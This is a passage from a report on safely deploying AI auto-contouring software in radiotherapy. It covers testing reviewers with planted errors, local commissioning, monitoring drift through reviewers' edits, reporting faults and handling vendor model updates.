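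If people draw 12 structures per patient and fail on 1% of them, about 11% of patients have at least one bad manual contour. A tool that draws 30 structures per patient and fails on 2% of them matches this rate if reviewers catch 80% of its failures. If only the same 12 structures count, reviewers need to catch only 50%. On these assumptions, even mediocre review could make the tool as safe as drawing by hand.

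However, the sums treat all errors as equally harmful. Someone who outlines the rectum by hand has to look at every slice, while someone who approves the software's outline can skip a few. The software may also repeat its mistake in similar patients at every hospital that uses it. Arjmandi and colleagues' results suggest that the better method depends on the structure, because editing did at least as well as drawing for the bladder but worse for the prostate. The reply is a good reason to test reviewers against a group that works without AI, rather than to assume that their review is good enough.

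### A test for reviewers

A reviewer test could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose past patients, so that no planted error can enter a live treatment plan. Experts draw reference contours without seeing the tool's output.
2. The researchers plant errors of the kinds the tool makes, including some that look plausible. They check that each one would break a dose limit or underdose the target if it went uncorrected.
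3. They plant an error in about one patient in five, and tell reviewers that errors may occur but not how many. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold, and a high share of bad contours could do the same.
4. Reviewers use their own planning system, with the department's usual time limit and interruptions.
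5. The researchers randomly assign other patients to a no-AI arm, in which the same staff contour by hand. They compare the number of serious errors in the final contours from both arms, leaving the planted cases out of this comparison because they would make the tool look worse than it is.
6. They count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects or rejects the contour. They also count correct contours that reviewers reject or make worse.

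The researchers have to set the minimum catch rate before the test. The next table lists how many errors they must plant to show, with 95% confidence, that the true catch rate exceeds a given minimum.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show a rate above 80% | Errors needed to show a rate above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |

With 30 errors and one patient in five affected, six reviewers would each see 25 patients, which is realistic for a large department. A team with a true catch rate of 95% would pass this test about 80% of the time but would fail the 61-error test more often than not. Showing a rate above 90% is therefore a job for manufacturers or groups of hospitals. They would also need extra cases, because several misses by one careless reviewer aren't independent.

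The most dangerous types of error need their own minimum detection rate. If a single minimum covered all errors, reviewers could pass by catching every missing organ while overlooking most errors at the front of the rectum.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some direct evidence suggests that checklists help reviewers catch errors. In a study by Nealon and colleagues, physicists caught 68% of errors without a checklist and 88% with one, although they all did the round without it first and may have improved with practice. Trainees randomly assigned to work with or without a shortened checklist caught 70% with it and 53% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants reported that the checklist didn't make reviews longer. Most physicists found the original 90-item version too long, and the researchers cut it to 18 items focused on the tool's particular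 failures.

Better displays can help too. In the hazard testing, two of four trainee oncologists overlooked an error in the choice of lymph nodes on a crowded prescription form. After the researchers separated the left and right sides of the neck on the form, all five members of a new group caught it. Extra labels may do less, since adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of structures made no difference in the margin experiment. That is a reason to be cautious about renaming contours as a safeguard. Training materials help even less if people don't read them, and only 29% of the trainees in the checklist study said they had gone through them all.

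An automated second check doesn't get tired. In *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues had a second model contour the same scan and treated a large disagreement between the two contours as a warning. This detected errors with an accuracy above 0.9 for most structures in the female pelvis. In *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks*, a similar method caught 81% of major errors and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable contours. When minor errors were included, it caught only 61% and wrongly flagged 20%.

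In the example at the start of the section, a check that caught 81% of the errors reviewers missed would reduce the share of patients with an uncaught error from 6% to about 1%. It would raise a false alarm once in every three or four patients, which seems tolerable. At the 20% rate, there would be about six false alarms per patient, and reviewers would soon ignore them. The calculation assumes that the check and the reviewer miss different errors. Two models trained on similar scans may both miss part of the same tumour-distorted organ, and a reviewer may take their agreement as proof that the contour is right.

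A second human reviewer could help for the same reason, but the evidence is indirect. Nealon and colleagues cite earlier research on treatment planning in general, in which physicists' plan reviews caught 63% of errors and combined checks by different professions caught 97%. In the NHS evaluation by Inverarity and colleagues, second reviewers thought that 13% of 184 sets of contours needed moderate or major edits. This suggests that a second review is worthwhile if a first reviewer had already corrected those contours, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that was the case. A second reviewer who sees only the approved contour is also exposed to the same anchoring as the first.

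Uncertainty displays are promising but less well supported. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* describes them as only a partial countermeasure to automation bias. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), oncologists edited contours for 35 patients first without an uncertainty map and then with one. This design can show whether editing changes when the maps are added, but part of any change could come from practice. The study also had no planted errors, so it can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

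Of the remedies, drawing some cases by hand takes the most staff time per patient. The argument for it rests mainly on experts' concern that staff who only review will lose the skills they need for difficult cases, when the software is most likely to fail. Hand-drawn cases can also be used to test reviewers. A department could pick one patient in 20 at random and have a clinician contour the main structures before opening the software's version, so that it can't influence their contours. Comparing these with a colleague's edits of the software's contours on the same scan would show where reviewers tend to leave the software's line in place.

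## Testing the tool locally and monitoring it in use

A reviewer is more likely to catch an error if the department already knows where the tool goes wrong on its own patients. The department learns this during commissioning, before the tool goes into use. It then needs monitoring to keep that knowledge current, because scanners, patients, software and staff habits change.

### Why an authorised tool can fail in a particular hospital

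The manufacturer tested the tool on other hospitals' scans, and small local differences can affect how well it works. Wang and colleagues studied a Beijing hospital that normally scans rectal cancer patients face down, but scans those who are too old or weak for this face up. Some of its contouring model's failures on the target and bladder occurred in patients lying face up. The hospital had trained the model on its own data, so a tool that a company trained elsewhere is presumably more likely to fail in such cases.

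Scan settings can have a similar effect. *Longitudinal Performance Assessment of an AI-Based Auto-Segmentation Tool Using Statistical Process Control*, by Hobbis, Chen and colleagues at WashU Medicine in St Louis, compared a commercial tool's contours with the versions that physicians approved. In the chest, Dice coefficients for six organs differed between scans with 2-millimetre and 3-millimetre slices. In the pelvis, the coefficient for only one organ differed between 1.5-millimetre and 3-millimetre slices. A department therefore can't assume that a setting that is harmless for one part of the body is harmless for another.

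The tool may also define an organ differently from the definition on which the department's dose limit is based. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of the bowel in cervical cancer, which the INTERLACE trial defined as the whole abdominal cavity and the EMBRACE II study as only the loops of bowel.

Staff can also misapply a good tool. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at a London hospital trust in which someone chose the wrong contouring tool for a brain patient, and it drew the brainstem badly.

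### What 20 cases can show

The Royal College of Radiologists' minimum of 20 local cases applies to each clinical protocol, so a department that treats prostate and rectal cancer would need two sets. Twenty cases are enough to reveal a consistent error. Suppose the tool places the front wall of the rectum an average of 2 millimetres too far back, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres between patients. Twenty cases would give the average error to within about 0.9 millimetres, so the shift would be clear.

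Rare failures are another matter. If a tool fails in a share f of patients, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| True failure rate | 20 cases | 60 cases | 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 78% |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 88% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

Two out of three 20-case commissioning tests would therefore miss a failure that affects 2% of patients. If a test of 20 cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, which is the value of f that solves (1 − f)^20 = 0.05. A department that treats 500 such patients a year could then have up to about 70 failures a year, even after a test with no failures.

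Deliberately choosing difficult cases makes a test much more likely to reveal a failure. In an invented example, a tool fails in 30% of patients with metal hips, who make up 5% of the department's patients, and in 0.5% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is about 2%, so a test on 20 consecutive patients has a 33% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the department instead tests five patients with metal hips and 15 others, the chance rises to 84%. But this helps only with causes of failure that somebody thought of beforehand, and the department can no longer estimate the overall failure rate directly from the sample.

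Pooling scans from different protocols can help when the protocols include the same anatomical structure. For example, if the tool had no femoral head failures in 60 scans from three pelvic protocols, the plausible upper limit on its failure rate for that structure would be about 5%, provided that the patients lie in the same position and the scans use similar settings.

To rule out a failure rate of 2%, a department needs about 150 patients without a failure. Few departments can draw reference contours for that many in advance. In an invited talk at ESTRO's 2026 meeting, Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna proposed validation in "shadow mode", followed by a phased introduction. In shadow mode, the software runs on new patients while staff continue to contour by hand without using its output. The department saves no time, but it gets reference contours from people who haven't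 seen the tool's version, which are hard to obtain once everyone uses the tool.

### From the intended use to the manual fallback

Before testing the tool, the department should write down which structures it wants the tool to contour, for which treatments and on which scans. If the aim is to save time, the department should also time its existing process, because it can't do this properly afterwards. The Royal College of Radiologists warns departments to make sure reviewing and correcting contours doesn't take longer than drawing them by hand.

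The test cases should cover both typical and difficult patients. The college's list of difficult cases includes very large and very small patients, earlier surgery, metalwork, image artefacts and missing contrast dye. For each case the department needs a reference contour, which can be a consensus, a STAPLE merge or a clinical contour that at least two clinicians have independently evaluated. Archived contours are the easiest to obtain, but a department that already uses another auto-contouring product should choose patients from before it was introduced. Otherwise the test would partly measure how closely the new tool resembles the old one.

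Clinicians should also look at every contour and rate it. Mackay, Little and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of the clinical assessment methods*, found that researchers had reused only three of 126 rating scales word for word, and that the scales ranged from two to 100 points. A department therefore can't easily compare its ratings with published ones. It can compare them with its own later ratings if it defines each point in writing, such as what counts as a major edit, and keeps the scale unchanged.

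The dose test comes next. The college expects it to need a larger sample than the geometric tests, because an error's effect on dose depends on where the tumour lies. Fewer patients may be enough for the prostate, where the target is always in roughly the same place. Dose tests are the slowest, so departments will be tempted to run them on only a few cases. If time is short, it seems better to test the organs that lie against the target in all 20 patients than to test every organ in five.

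These tests sometimes reveal a consistent mismatch, and the department then has to change either the tool's settings or its own practice. The trust that Mason and colleagues studied did both, though only after the tool had gone into use. Its staff thought the software drew the spinal cord less generously than they did, so they configured it to expand the contour by 1 millimetre. For the femoral heads, they changed their own rule to include the neck of the bone, as the software did. Such a change can affect the dose limits, because a limit on the percentage of an organ that receives a given dose has a different effect once the contour includes more bone. The college also suggests checking the safety margins around targets and organs, because the uncertainty of an auto-contour may differ from that of a manual one.

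The department should list every type of error it finds, with pictures, for training. The college's list is a good starting point. It includes holes and missing slices, a brainstem that overlaps the spinal cord or leaves a gap above it, an oesophagus pushed aside by a tumour, and unusual anatomy such as a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined.

The results then go into the scope of use. The table gives an invented example for one prostate protocol.

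| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Product, version and pelvic template |
| Scans | Planning CT, patient on his back, slices of 2 to 3 millimetres |
| Treatment | Prostate only, 20 sessions |
| Structures staff may use after review | Bladder, rectum, femoral heads |
| Use with extra care | Men with gel: check the rectal wall against the MRI scan, then on the CT |
| Do not use | Metal hips, earlier pelvic surgery, scans with an extended field of view, five-session treatment |
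| Who can suspend the tool | Lead physicist or lead oncologist |

An exclusion doesn't necessarily mean the tool performed badly. Five-session treatment is on this list because the department hasn't tested the tool for it, and high doses per session leave less room for error. Exclusions also need enforcement. If the software contours every scan automatically, a patient with a metal hip will have neat contours before anyone consults the document, so it is safer to filter out such patients before their scans reach the tool.

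Training should use the department's own error list and take place before staff get access to the tool. Departments should also plan for manual contouring during outages, which requires enough staff as well as the skill. If a department contours 40 patients a week and the tool saves 30 minutes on each, an outage adds 20 hours of work a week. An outage can also be permanent. DLCExpert's users lost its manufacturer when Mirada left the market, and the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to consider what would happen to a cloud-based or locally installed system if its manufacturer did the same.

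### How the professional guidance compares

For radiotherapy in the UK, the main document is the college's auto-contouring guidance of November 2024, which Mackay and colleagues published in journal form in 2026. ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) have a joint guideline, *A Joint ESTRO and AAPM Guideline for Development, Clinical Validation and Reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and Brock, 2024), whose authors agreed its 19 statements through a structured survey. *Validation of Synthetic Megavoltage Computed Tomography (MVCT) for Dose Calculation* reports that the guideline highly recommends quality assurance before a tool enters clinical use and again before an updated version is used.

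Diagnostic departments have separate documents. The UK has the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024). In the United States, the council of the American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The details below come from the text put to the council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

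| Guidance | Before clinical use | Once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists, radiotherapy | At least 20 local cases per protocol; geometric, dose, visual and timed tests | Test library rerun at least once a year and after any change in the imaging system |
| ESTRO and AAPM | Quality assurance | Quality assurance again before an updated tool returns to use |
| Royal College of Radiologists, diagnostic imaging | Record of starting performance; plan for local evidence | Performance monitoring and safety contingencies |
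| American College of Radiology | Tests on local data against targets fixed in advance | Continuous monitoring; log of accepted and rejected outputs; rules for taking a tool offline |

The documents agree that regulatory authorisation isn't enough and that testing has to continue after launch, but they differ, mainly in what they specify. The British radiotherapy guidance is the most useful on how to test a contour. The American parameter doesn't specify a number of cases, but it goes further on organisation. It recommends setting up a governance group, keeping an inventory of every tool and its version, and deciding in advance who may switch a tool off. It also expects the user to be a physician who could do the work without the AI, whereas a British radiotherapy department can entitle a radiographer or dosimetrist to approve contours.

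The scope of the American parameter includes software that measures organs and lesions but does not list radiotherapy contouring. Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, will also be of limited help to users of measurement tools. It compares AI results with findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. This works for a question such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, but most reports don't contain the outline used to make a measurement. The registry's current uses include bone age and breast density, but not the volume of an organ or tumour.

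The AAPM (2025) has issued a report on how physicists can independently validate "closed" or "black box" vendor systems, a description that fits most contouring tools. The American Society for Radiation Oncology has a task force working on guidance for commissioning and monitoring, according to ASTRONews (2026). AuntMinnie reports that the American College of Radiology's council agreed in May 2026 to develop an accreditation programme for imaging AI.

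### What a test library can and cannot detect

Drift can begin with changes in the scans, the software or the people. A hospital may replace a scanner, or upgrade the program that reconstructs its images, without considering the effect on the contouring tool. Its patients may become heavier or thinner, and the fat between organs affects how well software can separate them. The Royal College of Radiologists says that the same model can give different results after a change in hardware, memory or a supporting software library. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* points out that a new contouring guideline can also make the tool out of date, even if its output has not changed.

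The college's main safeguard is a local library of scans that the department has already used to assess the tool. Staff rerun the tool on these scans at least once a year and after changes, then compare the results with the earlier ones.

Running both software versions on the same scans makes this test sensitive. Suppose an organ's Dice coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.10 between patients, but the change between versions in the same patient has a standard deviation of 0.02. With 20 scans, the department can estimate the average change to within about 0.01. If it tested each version on a different group of 20 patients, it could estimate the change only to within about 0.06.

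However, a fixed library cannot show how well the tool works on images from a new scanner. If the department reruns the old scans through unchanged software, the results should be identical, however badly the tool performs on the new scanner's images. The college recommends adding cases to the library over time, and this is essential after a scanner change. The department should draw reference contours on scans from the new machine before relying on the tool to segment them.

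### What reviewers' edits can reveal

A department can collect information on every patient, without anyone having to draw extra contours, by comparing each draft with the approved contour. Two useful figures are the edit rate, which is the share of contours that reviewers changed, and the edit size, which can be measured as a surface Dice coefficient or a distance.

Mason and colleagues ran a script every two months for 18 months and analysed contours from 1,255 patients. About 40 people had reviewed the contours. The share of contours left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the mean surface Dice coefficient between draft and final contours rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Over the whole period, reviewers left only 10% of rectum contours and 15% of bladder contours unedited, compared with 62% of lung contours and 83% of spinal canal contours.

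The script also found real faults. In one two-month period, the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients, and the department reported this to the vendor. The script also found some airway and heart contours that reviewers had edited incorrectly. In every unusual case the researchers investigated, either somebody had corrected the software's contour or the problem had no clinical effect.

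Control charts can pick out such cases automatically. The department establishes the normal range of similarity between draft and final contours over an initial period, then investigates any contour that falls outside it. Nealon, Han and Kry (2024), in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, set their limits at three standard deviations and applied them to 500 head and neck patients. The charts flagged major edits in 1.0% of brains but 11% of left optic nerves. The causes included unexpected patient positions, departures from standard practice and differences between the software's contouring style and a dosimetrist's preferences.

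Hobbis and colleagues compared three months spread over a year, using 215 sets of contours. The mean Dice coefficient was 0.93 in the first month and 0.94 in the other two, so they concluded there was little measurable drift. Six organs still had more cases outside the control limits than expected, because of metal, disease or abnormal anatomy.

These results are only partly reassuring, because edits can't reveal an error that the reviewer accepted. If the tool cuts off part of the rectum and the reviewer approves the contour, the draft and the final version are identical and the script records perfect agreement. If the tool got worse while reviewers became less careful, the two changes could cancel out and leave the chart flat.

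### Why a falling edit rate is ambiguous

A department that sees fewer edits may have a better tool or worse reviewers, and there are several innocent explanations as well.

| Why editing fell | What else the department would see |
|---|---|
| The vendor improved the model | A sudden drop after the update, and better results on the test library |
| The department changed its contouring rule or the tool's settings | A drop in the affected structure only, from the date of the change |
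| Reviewers stopped making edits that don't affect the plan | Fewer edits far from the target, but as many as before close to it |
| Staff began using the tool for other treatments | No drop within any single type of treatment |
| Reviewers became less careful | A gradual drop, perhaps in some reviewers only, and more errors when someone checks unedited contours independently |

Mason and colleagues' audit contains examples of most of these. A model update reduced editing of the heart and pulmonary artery. Editing of the femoral heads and spinal cord fell after changes to local practice and settings. Staff began using brachial plexus contours for treatments where its dose limit is less strict, and learned to ignore errors in the spinal canal contour far from the target.

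Even excluding the three structures affected by updates or local changes, the share of unedited contours rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, while the mean surface Dice coefficient hardly changed. Reviewers had therefore mostly stopped making small edits, which fits their explanation that they no longer bothered with harmless corrections. But the coefficient had a tolerance of 3 millimetres, so it would not have shown whether reviewers had also stopped making 2-millimetre corrections to the rectal wall. Mason and colleagues think a combination of conscious choice and automation bias is likely.

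Breaking the figures down by reviewer helps reveal changes in how individuals edit. Nealon and colleagues plotted the editing of five dosimetrists over time, and it fell in 27 of 150 charts, possibly because of automation bias. In the audit by Doolan and colleagues, one radiographer's average agreement with the software fell from 0.95 to 0.66 in the ten days after the radiographer saw the results. Such a large change shows that feedback affects behaviour, but the new edits may not all have been necessary.

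However, differences between reviewers can have other causes. At Stanford, Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues examined 207 breast cancer plans for *Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*. Breast specialists edited 60% of the contours that served as planning targets, and other physicians edited 36%. The specialists may have known the lymph node anatomy better, or they may have trimmed the targets to spare the heart and lungs, since every lymph node edit made the volume smaller. The totals alone therefore don't show that the tool worked better for the non-specialists.

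It also makes sense to give more weight to edits that affect treatment. *A geometry and dose volume based performance monitoring of artificial intelligence models* describes a "local" surface Dice coefficient, which measures changes only near the target, and a second measure based on the difference in dose. The paper tests both on the bladder and anorectum in 50 patients. If the overall edit rate falls but the rate of edits near the target holds steady, reviewers are probably focusing on the edits that affect treatment.

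To find out whether a new version of the tool is better, someone has to judge unedited output without knowing which version drew it. Wang and colleagues did this after their hospital replaced its model in December 2024. In routine use, the mean Dice coefficient between draft and final contours rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for targets and from 0.88 to 0.95 for organs. Those figures could have risen simply because reviewers trusted the new model more and edited its drafts less. But two senior oncologists confirmed that the model had improved by rating unedited contours for 21 patients without knowing where the contours came from. The new model averaged 4.02 out of 5 and the old one 3.26.

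That comparison does not show whether reviewers had also become less careful. To check this, a department can ask a clinician to redraw the structures in a random sample of unedited contours without seeing the originals. If 60 such contours contain no error that would matter to treatment, the true rate of such errors among unedited contours is probably below 5%. If several contain one, the department should retest its reviewers with planted errors before treating the time saved as a benefit.

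### Reporting faults

A department should report a repeated error to the manufacturer even if its reviewers correct it every time, because reviewers at other hospitals may miss it. In Mason and colleagues' audit, the software's contour of the heart and pulmonary artery at first stopped too low. The department told the manufacturer, and a model update about six months after launch improved the contour.

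A useful report contains the version number, the original and corrected contours and, if privacy rules allow, the scan. The department can supply all of this only if it archives the software's original contours and records the dates each version was in use.

US hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. In the UK, staff can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and IR(ME)R also requires notification of significant unintended exposures. Mandatory rules usually do not cover a bad contour that a reviewer corrected, although reporting it could prevent an injury elsewhere. The American College of Radiology's text therefore recommends sorting possible safety events locally and agreeing in advance how staff should escalate them.

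### When the vendor updates the model

An update can improve a tool's contours for one organ and worsen them for another. In *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran three successive versions of AI-Rad Companion Organs RT on the same scans of 109 patients at a Tokyo hospital. To avoid checking all 28 organs against expert contours, they compared each version with the one before and looked closely only at organs whose outlines had changed. Across the two updates, nine organs exceeded the study's strict thresholds for change, and agreement with the expert contours had changed significantly for three.

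| Organ | What changed | Dice before and after | Mean Hausdorff distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | The new version left out the brainstem | 0.94 and 0.95 | 29 mm and 14 mm |
| Rectum | Some contours became shorter, and one patient had a stray piece elsewhere | 0.85 and 0.85 | 8 mm and 11 mm |
| Bladder | The border with the prostate usually improved | 0.94 and 0.96 | 7 mm and 5 mm |

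The clearest warning comes from the rectum, where the average Dice coefficient didn't change but the worst Hausdorff distance rose from 12 to 57 millimetres. The vendor's documents had not disclosed the change. Even the improved bladder model wrongly included the prostate in one patient. Tomita and colleagues also tried looser thresholds, of the kind people often use to call two contours nearly identical, and these would have missed the bladder update.

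A clinic could handle an update as follows:

1. It asks the vendor not to install new versions automatically, and to list every structure whose model, definition or processing has changed. An update under a predetermined change control plan may arrive without a new FDA clearance, so the absence of one doesn't mean that nothing has changed.
2. It runs the new version on the test library while staff continue to use the old one.
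3. It compares the two versions' outlines for every structure, including those the vendor lists as unchanged. A script can do this without any expert contours.
4. Where the outlines differ, it compares both versions with the reference contours, and clinicians look at the worst cases as well as the averages. If the structure lies near a target, the clinic repeats the dose test.
5. It checks whether any definition has changed. If the brain no longer includes the brainstem, a dose limit for the brain may need to change too.
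6. It accepts the update, accepts it for some structures only, or keeps the old version. It then revises the scope of use, tells reviewers about new errors and records the date.
7. It watches edits closely for the first few weeks and starts a new baseline for its control charts.

Some cloud software vendors may not let a customer keep the old version. The clinic should agree in the contract whether it can do so and how much notice it will get of a new version. If an untested version arrives anyway, the safest course is to contour by hand, at least for structures near the target, until the library test is complete.

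Measurement tools need another precaution, because a shift in measurements caused by an update can look like a change in the patient. For a spinal cord 10 millimetres across, a new version that draws the edge 0.1 millimetres farther out increases the measured cross-sectional area by 4%. This would make a patient whose cord had shrunk by 4% since the last visit appear stable. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* (2025) describes an automatic check for developers that compares the areas measured by each new model with those from the previous stable version and sends the model back for more work if the shift is too large. A hospital can protect individual patients more directly by remeasuring the old scan with the new version before comparing the two visits.
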